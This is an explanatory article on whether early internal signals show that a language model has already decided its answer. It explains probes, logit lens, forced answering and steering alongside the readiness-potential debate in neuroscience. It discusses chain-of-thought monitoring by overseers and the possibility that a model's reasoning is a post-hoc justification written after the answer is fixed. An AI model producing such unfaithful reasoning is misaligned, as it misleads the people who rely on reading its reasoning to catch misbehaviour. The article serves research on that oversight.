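# When a language model has decided, and what early internal signals show

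## How a model reaches an answer and how its internal states are read

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer a question. In one example, a model has to judge whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Before it writes anything, a researcher copies some of the numbers inside the model and feeds them to a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from such numbers. The probe predicts "yes". The model then writes 300 words about who Mbappé is and what the phrase means in football, and answers "yes". Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put this question to several small models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*; the 300-word length is only illustrative.

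The model may have already decided and written the 300 words afterwards as a justification. Or the probe may have detected only a leaning, which the reasoning could still have reversed. It may also have detected something about the question itself. If most sentences about famous footballers in the training examples were plausible, a probe could do well by detecting famous footballers. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar case, the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that precedes voluntary movements.

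Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is a poor record of how a model's answer arose if the model produces it after the answer is fixed. This is a practical problem for people who oversee AI systems. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) for reading this text to look for an intent to misbehave, though they called the method imperfect and possibly fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

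Detecting a model's answer early could also save computing time, since every extra word of reasoning uses more of it. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) examines stopping a model once its answer has stopped changing. When a model can run code or use other software, an early signal might also warn of a harmful action. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review when it detects concerning behaviour. A signal that arrives before the action leaves more time for either response.

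### Writing one token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the list, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update roughly as follows:

h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention + feed-forward

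Here h is the list of numbers, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already at this token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a 400-token reply produces about 52 million numbers that a researcher could inspect.

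Attention works as a weighted average. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". When the model computes the activation for "please", the attention step might give 31% of the weight to "refund", 44% to "order" and 25% to "please" itself. The weights depend on the text, but a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

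Much of the research on early signals relies on the rule that a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole question, so researchers often place a probe there. Activations also stay the same when more text is added after them. This allowed Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, to let a model finish its reply, run the complete text through the model again in one pass, and collect the activations from every point of interest.

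The rule also lets the question influence the answer by two routes. The question can shape the reasoning text, which then shapes the answer, or the answer's tokens can draw on the question directly and bypass the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful when the information passes through the reasoning text. Both routes are available on every run, and a reader can't tell from the reply which one the information took.

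After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. With z for a token's score and T for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

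Rounded to whole percentages, the probabilities come out as follows:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, here "look up the order". Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1.0 it would pick something else in more than a third of draws. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the reply.

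Sampling the next token is the only deliberately random step. Hydari and Iqbal explain that, given the same text and the same numerical conditions, the layers compute the same activations every time. This limits what any probe can predict before the reasoning starts. Suppose a researcher asks the Mbappé question 100 times at temperature 0.7, the setting Cox and colleagues used, and the model answers "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times. The activation at the last token of the prompt is the same in all 100 runs, so the probe's reading is too. At best, the probe could predict the 70% chance of a "yes". It could not identify the 30 runs that will end in "no", because whatever makes them different has not happened yet.

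Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so in principle the prompt fixes the whole reply. In practice, replies from commercial services can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mostly to the number of requests that a server processes together, because a different batch size changes the order of some additions and therefore how the results are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write long reasoning, small rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into quite different reasoning texts.

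### Early in the layers and early in the text

A model's activations can be pictured as a grid, with the tokens of the text running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. "Early" can mean in a lower layer or at a token nearer the start of the text, and the two are easy to confuse.

The logit lens is used to study how early in a model's layers a token appears. Normally the model converts an activation into token scores only after the last layer. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same conversion at, say, layer 10 to see which token the model would produce if processing stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model later uses may not appear as a high-ranking token at all. All the layers run within the computation of a single token, so if "yes" appears at layer 10 and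 remains through layer 32, the model has written no text in between.

In the Mbappé case, "early" means early in the text. The probe's reading came 300 words before the answer, though it may well have come from a high layer. An activation at layer 30 of the prompt's last token comes late in the processing of that token but early in the reply. Researchers usually try many layers and report the one where the probe does best, so a result about the time before the reasoning begins often comes from a middle or higher layer. From here on, "early" means early in the text unless noted otherwise.

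### Probes and how to score them

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes under that name, for networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a researcher can put one at every layer and take readings without affecting the network.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

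p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the activation has two numbers instead of thousands, the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is 0. For the activation (1.2, −0.4), the total is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the probe predicts "yes". For (−0.5, 0.3), the total is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33, so it predicts "no".

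To find the weights, a researcher needs a few hundred or more finished runs. Each run supplies an activation from the chosen layer and token, and a label, which in this research is usually the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Cox and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the activations of all the training runs that ended in "yes", subtracted the average of those that ended in "no", and scored each new activation by how closely its direction matched the result. Either way, the probe takes in one activation and returns one number, and the researcher tests it on questions not used in training.

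Some probes use activations from more than one token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to probe the model throughout long reasoning texts, where no single token's activations reliably encode the answer. Their probe learns a weighted average of the activations of all the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each of four answer options.

A successful linear probe shows that, by a given layer and token, the information needed to predict its target is in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The words of a question may already contain everything that a powerful enough predictor would need to work out a model's answer, but in a form that is harder to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a table of raw computer code. The table contains all the information in the picture, but no human could quickly recognise the lion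 from it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, add that a probe may be reading something merely correlated with its target. For instance, many words are almost always used as nouns, so a probe for grammatical category can score well by recognising individual words.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as the area under the curve (AUC). On a set of labelled test cases, this is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three runs that ended in "yes" got scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that ended in "no" got 0.6 and 0.2. The "yes" run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by ten would leave the AUC unchanged. An AUC of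 0.95 therefore does not mean that 95% of the predictions are right, or show how far to trust the prediction for a particular run.

### Forced answering and steering

Forced answering requires no access to the model's activations. A researcher cuts the reasoning text short, adds an instruction to answer at once, and records the result, called the stop-now answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this after every sentence. In one of their problems, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four televisions. The model has to work out what share of the whole population has at least four. After its first sentence, the reasoning contains only a restated premise, but by the third it includes the multiplication.

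The input is the question and part of the reasoning, and the output is an answer or, in the version that Boppana and colleagues used, a probability for each option. They point out that the model runs through its layers a few more times between the cut and the answer, so some of the work may happen after the cut, in response to the instruction. The stop-now answer also reflects what the model would say if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would say if it carried on.

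Neither probing nor forced answering tests whether the early signal affects the final answer. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction v to the model's activations during a run, h′ = h + αv, and checking whether the answer changes. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". The direction is usually the same difference between averages that can serve as a probe. In the two-number example, let v be (1.6, −0.4) and α be −1. The activation (1.2, −0.4) becomes (−0.4, 0), and the probe's reading drops from 0.88 to 0.31. The push was bound to change the reading, so researchers look at what the model then writes.

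Steering requires a model whose activations the researcher can change while it runs. The researcher adds a direction to those activations, choosing its strength, the layer and the tokens. The model then produces new replies, which researchers usually summarize with a flip rate, the share of runs in which the answer switched. Cox and colleagues added their direction at every token after the prompt, and Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. In both cases, the steering continued throughout the reasoning, past the point where the probe had taken its reading. Strong enough steering in any direction can also garble a model's output and change answers by accident. To check for this, Cox and colleagues repeated the runs with random directions of the same length, at right angles to the original, and compared the flip rates.

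## The readiness potential and how its interpretation changed

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described the readiness potential, a negative drift in voltage near the motor areas of the brain that begins a second or more before a person makes a voluntary movement. They found it by averaging electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, taken through electrodes on the scalp, of people who moved at times of their own choosing. Participants had to pause for at least 15 seconds but no more than about 25 between movements, according to *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012).

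Other brain activity usually hides this drift in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them. Activity with no fixed relation to the movement mostly cancels out (with 40 recordings it shrinks to about a sixth), and the drift remains. Kornhuber and Deecke interpreted the drift as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing the movement, and hardly anyone questioned this for more than 40 years.

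### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested whether people already know they are about to move when the brain starts preparing, a second before the movement. Students watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they could flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. In most sessions they were told to let the urge come on its own, without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt that they wanted to move. The corresponding time became known as W. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which served as time zero.

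Each series of 40 movements produced 40 reported times and one averaged EEG trace. Six students took part, but one student's recordings were mostly too poor to use. The researchers sorted the series by the shape of the ramp and by whether the students remembered planning any of the movements.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Average start of the ramp | Average W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 ms before | 233 ms before |
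| No planning, usual form of ramp | 20 | 535 ms before | 192 ms before |
| No planning, short late ramp | 5 | 270 ms before | 183 ms before |

In the 20 series in the middle row, the ramp began about 350 milliseconds before the students felt that they wanted to move. Libet and colleagues checked the clock reports by giving the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students placed the pulses 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this moves W closer to the movement, which widens the gap. The students also reported that they had begun to move 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the method is probably not accurate to within a few tens of milliseconds, but an error of that size could not close a gap of 350 milliseconds.

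The paper concluded that the brain can begin a free, spontaneous act unconsciously, before the person has any recallable awareness of a decision. On this early-decision account, the brain commits to the movement around the time the ramp begins, and everything afterwards carries out the decision.

The 350 milliseconds is the difference between two averages. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they could record a meaningful ramp only for a whole series of movements, so they could not compare its start with W for any single movement. They assumed that the two would vary together. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, cite several later studies in which they did not, which casts some doubt on the idea that one leads to the other.

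### How noise can produce a slow ramp

Schurger and colleagues proposed that no decision takes place when the ramp begins. They borrowed the accumulator, a model that psychologists use for judgements such as whether a shape in the fog is a car. In this model, evidence adds up over time, and the person responds once the total reaches a threshold. Libet's students had no evidence that it was better to move now than half a second later. In their case, according to the proposal, the accumulator adds up a weak, constant push to move at some point, plus random fluctuations in brain activity.

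A computer simulates the accumulator in small steps of time, Δt. At each step the total x changes by

Δx = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

and the movement follows when x reaches the threshold. I is the drift, the constant push, which the researchers attribute to the instruction to produce a movement on every trial. The leak, k, drains away a fixed share of the total at each step, so a high total loses more than a low one. The last term is the noise. For every step the computer draws a new random number ξ, positive or negative, with an average of zero, and c sets its size. The noise grows with the square root of time because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel.

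Gavenas and colleagues reused the values from 2012: a drift of 0.11, a leak of 0.5, a noise size of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time steps of a thousandth of a second. At the start of a trial, x is zero, so nothing leaks, and the drift adds 0.00011 per step. When x reaches 0.22, the leak removes 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.001 per step, which is also 0.00011, so the two cancel. Without noise, x would stay at 0.22 and the person would never move. Noise is needed to raise x the remaining 0.078 to the threshold. A typical random push in one step is about 0.003, nearly 30 times the drift, but it is as likely to go down as up. Over several seconds, x wanders above and below 0.22 and eventually reaches 0.298.

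Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 such runs. One crosses the threshold after 4 seconds and another after 12. The researcher cuts out the last few seconds before each crossing, aligns these pieces so that every crossing falls at time zero, and averages them, just as Kornhuber and Deecke did with their recordings. Every run is at 0.298 at time zero because the runs were aligned at their crossings. A tenth of a second before the crossing, most runs must have been fairly close to 0.298, since x rarely moves far in so short a time. Two seconds before the crossing, they could have been at many different levels, and their average is closer to the usual 0.22.

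A simplified calculation, which ignores the start of the trial and lets x cross the threshold freely, gives the shape. Across all moments when x equals 0.298, its average value t seconds earlier is 0.22 + 0.078 × e^(−0.5t).

| Time before the crossing | Average of x |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.231 |
| 2 seconds | 0.249 |
| 1 second | 0.267 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.281 |
| 0 seconds | 0.298 |

The average climbs slowly, then faster, and when inverted it looks much like a readiness potential. The climb is steeper for first crossings, which trigger a movement, because those runs had to stay below the threshold until the end. No particular event occurred in the simulation two seconds or one second before the crossing. Many runs that reached 0.267 sank back, and the researcher left those stretches out of the average because no crossing followed. The length of the ramp depends on the leak, k, which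 sets how long a fluctuation lasts. A larger k would shorten the ramp without making any decision later.

Schurger and colleagues therefore reserved the word "decision" for the crossing of the threshold, which they placed about 150 milliseconds before the movement. On this late-decision account, people are unaware of a decision half a second before they move because they have not made one yet, which removes Libet's puzzle. The timing fits the reports of the 16 people in their experiment, who placed their urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before they pressed the button.

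They chose the model's drift, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving, then checked whether the same values would also produce the ramp. The simulated ramp accounted for 96% of the variation in the recorded ramp's average shape between 3 and 0.15 seconds before the movement.

In the other test, they interrupted people doing Libet's task with a click at random times, as a signal to press the button immediately. If activity is always drifting up and down, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when a click comes, and the person should then respond quickly. The researchers compared each person's fastest third of responses with the slowest third and found that the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fast responses. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict when it would come. They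 also had not become readier as the trial went on, because fast and slow responses were spread evenly over the waiting period.

According to the paper, the ramp could reflect fluctuations without a goal, but the experiments did not prove that it does. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (2021) later called for reassessing what the signal can contribute to the debate on free will.

### A comparison with trials that end without a movement

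Experiments on the readiness potential had mostly examined recordings that end in a movement. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compare this to studying people's weight before they start a diet. On average, dieters will have gained weight beforehand, but they did not decide to diet on the day the gain began. A study of dieters alone would also miss the many people who gain weight and never diet.

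To find out how often the ramp occurs without a movement, the researchers showed people a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each picture, a word on the screen showed whether the slide would be manual or automatic. On manual slides, participants looked at the picture for at least about three seconds and then pressed a button whenever they wanted to move on. On automatic slides, they only watched, and the computer changed the picture after a delay drawn from that person's recent manual viewing times, so the wait was similar. Seventeen people took part, but the researchers discarded data from two because their recordings were noisy. The other 15 each completed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

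The familiar ramp appeared before the button presses. The researchers trained a classifier to tell manual from automatic trials using half a second of EEG at a time, and moved this window towards the slide change. If the brain was committed to the press a second beforehand, the classifier should have been able to separate the two kinds of trial by then. They used the same three methods to find when the ramp began and when the classifier's accuracy rose above chance.

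| Method of finding the start | Ramp in the average | Classifier above chance |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1.13 s before | 0.44 s before |
| 90% of the area under the curve | 0.77 s before | 0.34 s before |
| Statistical test at each moment | 0.53 s before | 0.10 s before |

By the strictest method, the classifier stayed near chance until a tenth of a second before the press. A few participants accounted for much of the earlier rise in the averaged curve. For the typical participant, the AUC did not rise reliably above 0.5 until 0.02 seconds after the press. The average AUC across participants reached 0.87 just after the movement. A weaker ramp also appeared before the automatic changes, when nobody pressed anything, and may have occurred because people anticipated the next picture.

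The researchers then ran the same algorithm with the comparison many earlier studies had used. They took the "no movement" examples from the same manual trials, between 3 and 2.5 seconds before the press, instead of from automatic trials. The classifier now appeared to detect the coming movement one to two seconds earlier, depending on the measure. EEG changes slowly, so two windows close together in time look alike and two windows farther apart look different. A classifier can therefore learn to tell late from early whether or not a movement is coming.

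The researchers showed this with simulated data. One set of 1,400 trials came from an accumulator, aligned to its threshold crossings. Another consisted of pink noise, a random signal in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, and contained no event. The researchers randomly labelled half the trials in each set "active" and half "passive". The AUC stayed around 0.5 with the matched comparison, as it must with random labels. It rose well above chance long before time zero when the earlier window was the comparison, although they had built no early signal into the data. They make a related criticism of *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, which reports prediction several seconds ahead. Its comparison segments were chosen at random, but only from trials that ended in a movement.

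The journal eLife published the study together with two reviews, and the researchers have not yet revised it in response. One reviewer mainly objected that the central claim rests on finding no difference between the two conditions in a sample of 15 people. A classifier that detects the large changes around a button press may miss smaller ones half a second earlier. The averaged AUC is already slightly above 0.5 more than a tenth of a second before the press, and the averaged traces of the two conditions visibly separate about half a second before it. The reviewer also questioned some of the signal processing, which may have added noise and hidden weak effects.

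The same reviewer pointed out that each reading draws on half a second of data, so the one labelled 0.1 seconds before the press includes activity from as early as 0.6 seconds before. This seems a smaller problem, because windows that ended earlier contained only the earlier activity and gave results close to chance. The other reviewer noted that the conditions differ in whether the person moves, so the study measures when a movement becomes detectable, not when an intention does.

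Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept some of these limits. Individual neurons could carry an early commitment that scalp electrodes do not detect, and some participants were predictable about as early as their ramp began. The slideshow task also differed slightly from Libet's, although three more people who did a version of his task produced similar results. The researchers argue that any remaining mismatch should have made the conditions easier to tell apart. That is a good point, particularly since participants knew from the start of each trial whether they would press. The experiment gives strong reason to distrust early predictions that lack a matched control, but weaker reason to believe that there is no early signal.

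### Predicting which button a person will press

The readiness potential concerns when people move, whereas Soon and colleagues (2008) studied which of two movements people choose. Participants freely decided when to press a button, and whether to press the left or the right one, while a brain scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen. Using scans from several seconds before people reported having decided, a classifier could distinguish left presses from right presses with around 60% accuracy, somewhat better than chance. The lack of trials without a movement matters less here than for the readiness potential, because the classifier compares one press with another.

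*Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) showed with a simulation that aligning recordings to the button press can still mislead. In the simulation, a walker takes random steps left or right along a line with a wall at each end. Each wall has a button that lights a lamp, but the buttons have power only at rare, random moments, so usually the walker presses a button, nothing happens, and the walk continues. The researchers stored the steps before each flash, labelled them "left" or "right" according to the lamp, and used them to train the same kind of classifier that Soon and colleagues had used.

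The classifier did better than chance long before the flash because the walker moves slowly and the researchers counted backwards from a known outcome. A walker who will be at the left wall in ten steps is probably already in the left half of the room. But someone watching the walker live could not use this, because they would not know that a flash was ten steps away. The power comes on so rarely that the walker will normally cross the whole room many times before the next flash, so the walker's current position gives almost no help in guessing which lamp will light next. When the researchers let the walker jump to any position at each step, the position just before a flash carried no information about which lamp it would be.

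People are bad at choosing at random and tend to fall into patterns, so their past choices can also help predict the next one. Lages and Jaworska (2012) gave a classifier only the buttons that a person had pressed on earlier trials, and no brain data, and its accuracy was comparable to that reported from brain scans. Brain activity before a choice might therefore reflect the previous choice or a habit rather than the new decision. Above-chance accuracy from brain scans means little until researchers have compared it with the accuracy of obvious alternatives, such as predicting from past choices.

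### Choices that matter, and movements that people cancel

In Libet's task, the timing of a student's wrist flex has no consequences. Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared such arbitrary choices with consequential ones by asking participants to choose between two charities. In some blocks, their choice could earn their preferred charity 1,000 dollars. In others, both charities would receive 500 dollars whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices and was absent, or at least much weaker, before the consequential ones. So even if the readiness potential did mark an early decision in Libet's task, that conclusion may not apply to decisions people make for reasons.

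Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured how late a person can cancel a movement. They trained a computer to detect each participant's readiness potential and show a stop signal when it predicted a movement. People could usually cancel if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If it came later, they started to move anyway, so the researchers called this the point of no return. The readiness potential, averaged over many movements, is usually well under way by then.

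A defender of the early-decision account could answer that people often decide something and then change their minds. The disagreement would then be partly about what "decision" means. The stop-signal experiment does not rule out an early decision that a person can still abandon, but it places commitment within the last fifth of a second before movement, close to when the slideshow classifier began to succeed.

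### Objections to the accumulator

The late-decision account also has problems. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) points out that nobody has measured the random fluctuations that drive the model. Researchers infer them from how well the model fits averaged EEG and waiting times. A good fit supports the model only to the extent that other models fit worse.

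Bogler and colleagues showed that a different model does about as well. In a linear ballistic accumulator, activity starts each trial at a random level and rises in a straight line, with a random slope, until it reaches the threshold. No noise enters along the way, so the time of the movement is settled at the start of the trial, as early as a decision could be. This model also produces plausible waiting times and a readiness potential. It can even explain the experiment with the clicks, because activity already close to the threshold would allow a fast response. They do not claim that this model is right, only that the data so far do not settle whether the decision is early or late.

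Their other main objection is that summaries of the accumulator overstate the role of its noise. With the 2012 values, the drift contributes about 0.7 units on the way to an average crossing, and the noise about zero, because its ups and downs cancel. They compare the drift to a strong person pushing against a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. Both are needed to open the door, but the strong person supplies most of the force. In their simulations, 52.7% of runs crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the drift was still raising the average, so the drift does more than bring activity into range and leave the rest to chance.

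This corrects the usual description of the model, but it does less to support the claim that the decision is made early. The drift is the same on every trial, so it cannot explain why a person moved after 4 seconds on one occasion and after 12 on another. In the accumulator model, only the noise can explain that difference, as Bogler and colleagues agree. The drift might represent a standing intention to move fairly soon, which Libet's students adopted when they agreed to the instructions.

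It is also unclear which part of the process the electrodes pick up. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, suggested that the EEG may reflect the noise that enters the accumulator rather than the accumulated total. This version of the model uses noise that changes slowly, as brain activity does. If it is right, the shape of the ramp should depend on how long the person had waited, and the data from 2012 matched this prediction. Gavenas and colleagues later looked for this dependence in their own recordings and did not find it.

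Some evidence suggests that the signal does reflect planning. In Libet's experiment, the ramp began about half a second earlier in the series where students remembered having planned some of their movements. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) measured how much the EEG varied between trials. Participants waited for a target to appear. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others only when told to. The variation fell more before chosen skips, which suggests that the brain goes through a fairly consistent process beforehand. The drop alone does not refute the accumulator, because recordings aligned to a threshold crossing would also grow more alike as they approached it, but the difference between chosen and instructed skips is harder to explain this way.

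*Free Will and Neuroscience* quotes work by Alexander and colleagues, who found that the readiness potential also appeared with decisions that involved no movement, and that its size did not depend significantly on whether a person moved. If the potential reflects preparation, it is probably not preparation of a particular muscle.

### Asking people in the middle of the ramp

Libet's students reported their intentions after they had moved. Other studies interrupt people before they move and ask whether they were already preparing to. Earlier studies of this kind found a ramp before the interruption when people answered "yes" and none when they answered "no", which favoured the older view that the signal accompanies an intention. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some "yes" trials came from people who were about to move and could no longer stop. Those trials would show a ramp under any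 interpretation of the signal.

In their experiment, 24 students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded first, at a random time, and the students had to hold back any movement and then say whether they had been preparing to move. If they still pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, the researchers classed the trial separately as a failure to stop. On average, students said they had been preparing to move in 27% of the trials with a tone, that they had not in 40%, and that they were unsure in 9%. The other 24% were failures to stop.

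Twenty students had a clear enough readiness potential for the EEG analysis. A ramp preceded the tone in the failures to stop. The researchers found no difference between the "yes" and "no" trials in the quarter-second before the tone, and the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When they added the failures to stop back to the "yes" answers, a ramp appeared for "yes", much as in the earlier studies.

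The same analysis clearly separated failures to stop from "no" trials but gave only weak evidence that failures to stop differed from "yes" trials, which limits the result. Each student had on average only about 20 "yes" trials and 16 failures to stop, so a modest difference between those two groups would be hard to detect. A different signal shortly before the tone, a drop in certain faster brain rhythms over the motor area that controls the pressing hand, did vary with the answers. People may well have been reporting something real about their preparation, even if it wasn't the readiness potential.

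The researchers then simulated three explanations. In the early-decision version, a strong input switches on and drives activity to the threshold, and a person asked after the input switches on answers "yes". This produced a ramp before "yes" but not before "no", unlike the recordings. The linear model of Bogler and colleagues also produced a difference that the recordings lacked. The noisy accumulator matched the recordings only if people were assumed to answer according to whether activity rises or falls in the 200 milliseconds or so after the tone. It also failed when the simulated answers depended on the level of activity at the tone.

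If that assumption is correct, the students worked out part of their answer after hearing the tone. The same concern applies to forced answering in language models. The simulation also gives the first direct reason to prefer a model with noise to one with a straight line fixed in advance, although it depends on a guess about how people inspect their own preparation. Schurger co-wrote both this paper and the original model, so a test by researchers who favour the rival model would carry more weight.

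The dispute involves three errors. The first is to read noise as intention. A fluctuation that happened to end in a movement looks purposeful once a researcher has discarded all the fluctuations that did not. The second is to read an average as a single event. The 535-millisecond figure comes from traces that each combine 40 recordings, and perhaps none of the movements had a ramp that began at that moment. The third is to mistake a signal for the process it often accompanies, such as treating a ramp as a decision to press a button when the ramp also precedes automatic slide changes. Researchers who collect probe readings from language model runs with a known final answer can make all three errors. However, they can restart a model from the same text as often as they like to see whether the outcome repeats, which Libet could not do with a student half a second before a movement.

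## What "decided" can mean

When a probe predicts "yes" 300 words before a model writes "yes", the claim that the model had already decided could mean at least five things. Some can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Short name | Claim about the present point in the text | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | An observer could forecast the final answer from the model's present state | Forecasts that prove right on new runs |
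| Available | The model would give this answer if it had to stop now | Forced answering at this point |
| Settled | The stop-now answer will not change again | Forced answering at every later point until the run ends |
| Robust | The final answer would survive contrary text or evidence | Runs that continue after a researcher inserts such text, next to runs without it |
| Causal | Something in the present state brings the answer about | A change to that part of the state that also changes the answer |

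### How the claims come apart

A researcher can measure predictability directly by restarting the model many times from the same text and counting the final answers. If 70 of 100 continuations end in "yes", the outcome forecast for "yes" is about 70%. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applies this method after every reasoning step and reports that models are often uncertain at first and converge on one course of action as they reason. The method needs too many continuations to be practical while a model is in use, so researchers also train probes to estimate the forecast from activations.

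An observer can sometimes predict a model's final answer before the model is able to give it. A model that is good at long multiplication will almost certainly end with the right product, so anyone with a calculator can forecast its answer from the question. But if the model had to answer after its first line of working, it might well get the product wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, describe two imaginary runs that each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If the model had to answer immediately, it would have a 75% chance of being correct in one run and a 25% chance in the other. A researcher who had only the forecast of the final answer could not tell the two runs apart.

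An available answer may also change later, and researchers disagree about which point to call the commitment. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and forced answering at six points in the reasoning gives 12, 15, 12, 15, 15 and 15. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment at the first correct stop-now answer, which is at point two. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also requires all later answers to be correct, which moves the commitment to point four. Under either definition, a run that gave 12 at all six points counts as uncommitted. The settling point is the point after which the stop-now answer never changes, whether or not it is correct. The first run settles at point four, and the run that always gave 12 settles at point one.

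These differences matter because early answers are often unstable. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but their stop-now answers got worse during the reasoning and stabilized only near the end. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where models move through a grid world, the preferred move switched six times on average before it settled. An answer has settled only if all later stop-now answers match it, so nobody can observe at the time that it has settled.

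A settled answer need not be robust. If nothing later in the run challenged the answer, we can't tell from that run whether it would have survived a challenge. An answer might also survive one kind of challenge, such as the sentence "wait, that's wrong", but change after another, such as a worked counterexample. Anyone who claims that a model has passed a point of no return should therefore state what kind of text or evidence can no longer change the answer.

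The causal claim is trivially true of the activations as a whole, because every later token depends on the activations before it. The claim is more interesting when it is about a particular part of the state, such as the direction that a probe reads. A probe that detects famous footballers may predict "yes" very well even if the direction it reads has no influence on the answer. Conversely, a feature can influence the answer without making it easy to predict, for example by raising the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60%.

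### When the prompt fixes the whole reply

An answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it. Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the whole reply, so an observer could run a copy of the model and learn the answer before the original had written a word. If predictability were enough for a decision, the model would have decided every answer by the end of the prompt, including those it reaches only after thousands of tokens of calculation. But the copy finds such an answer by doing the same calculation, so the answer need not have existed in any usable form at the start.

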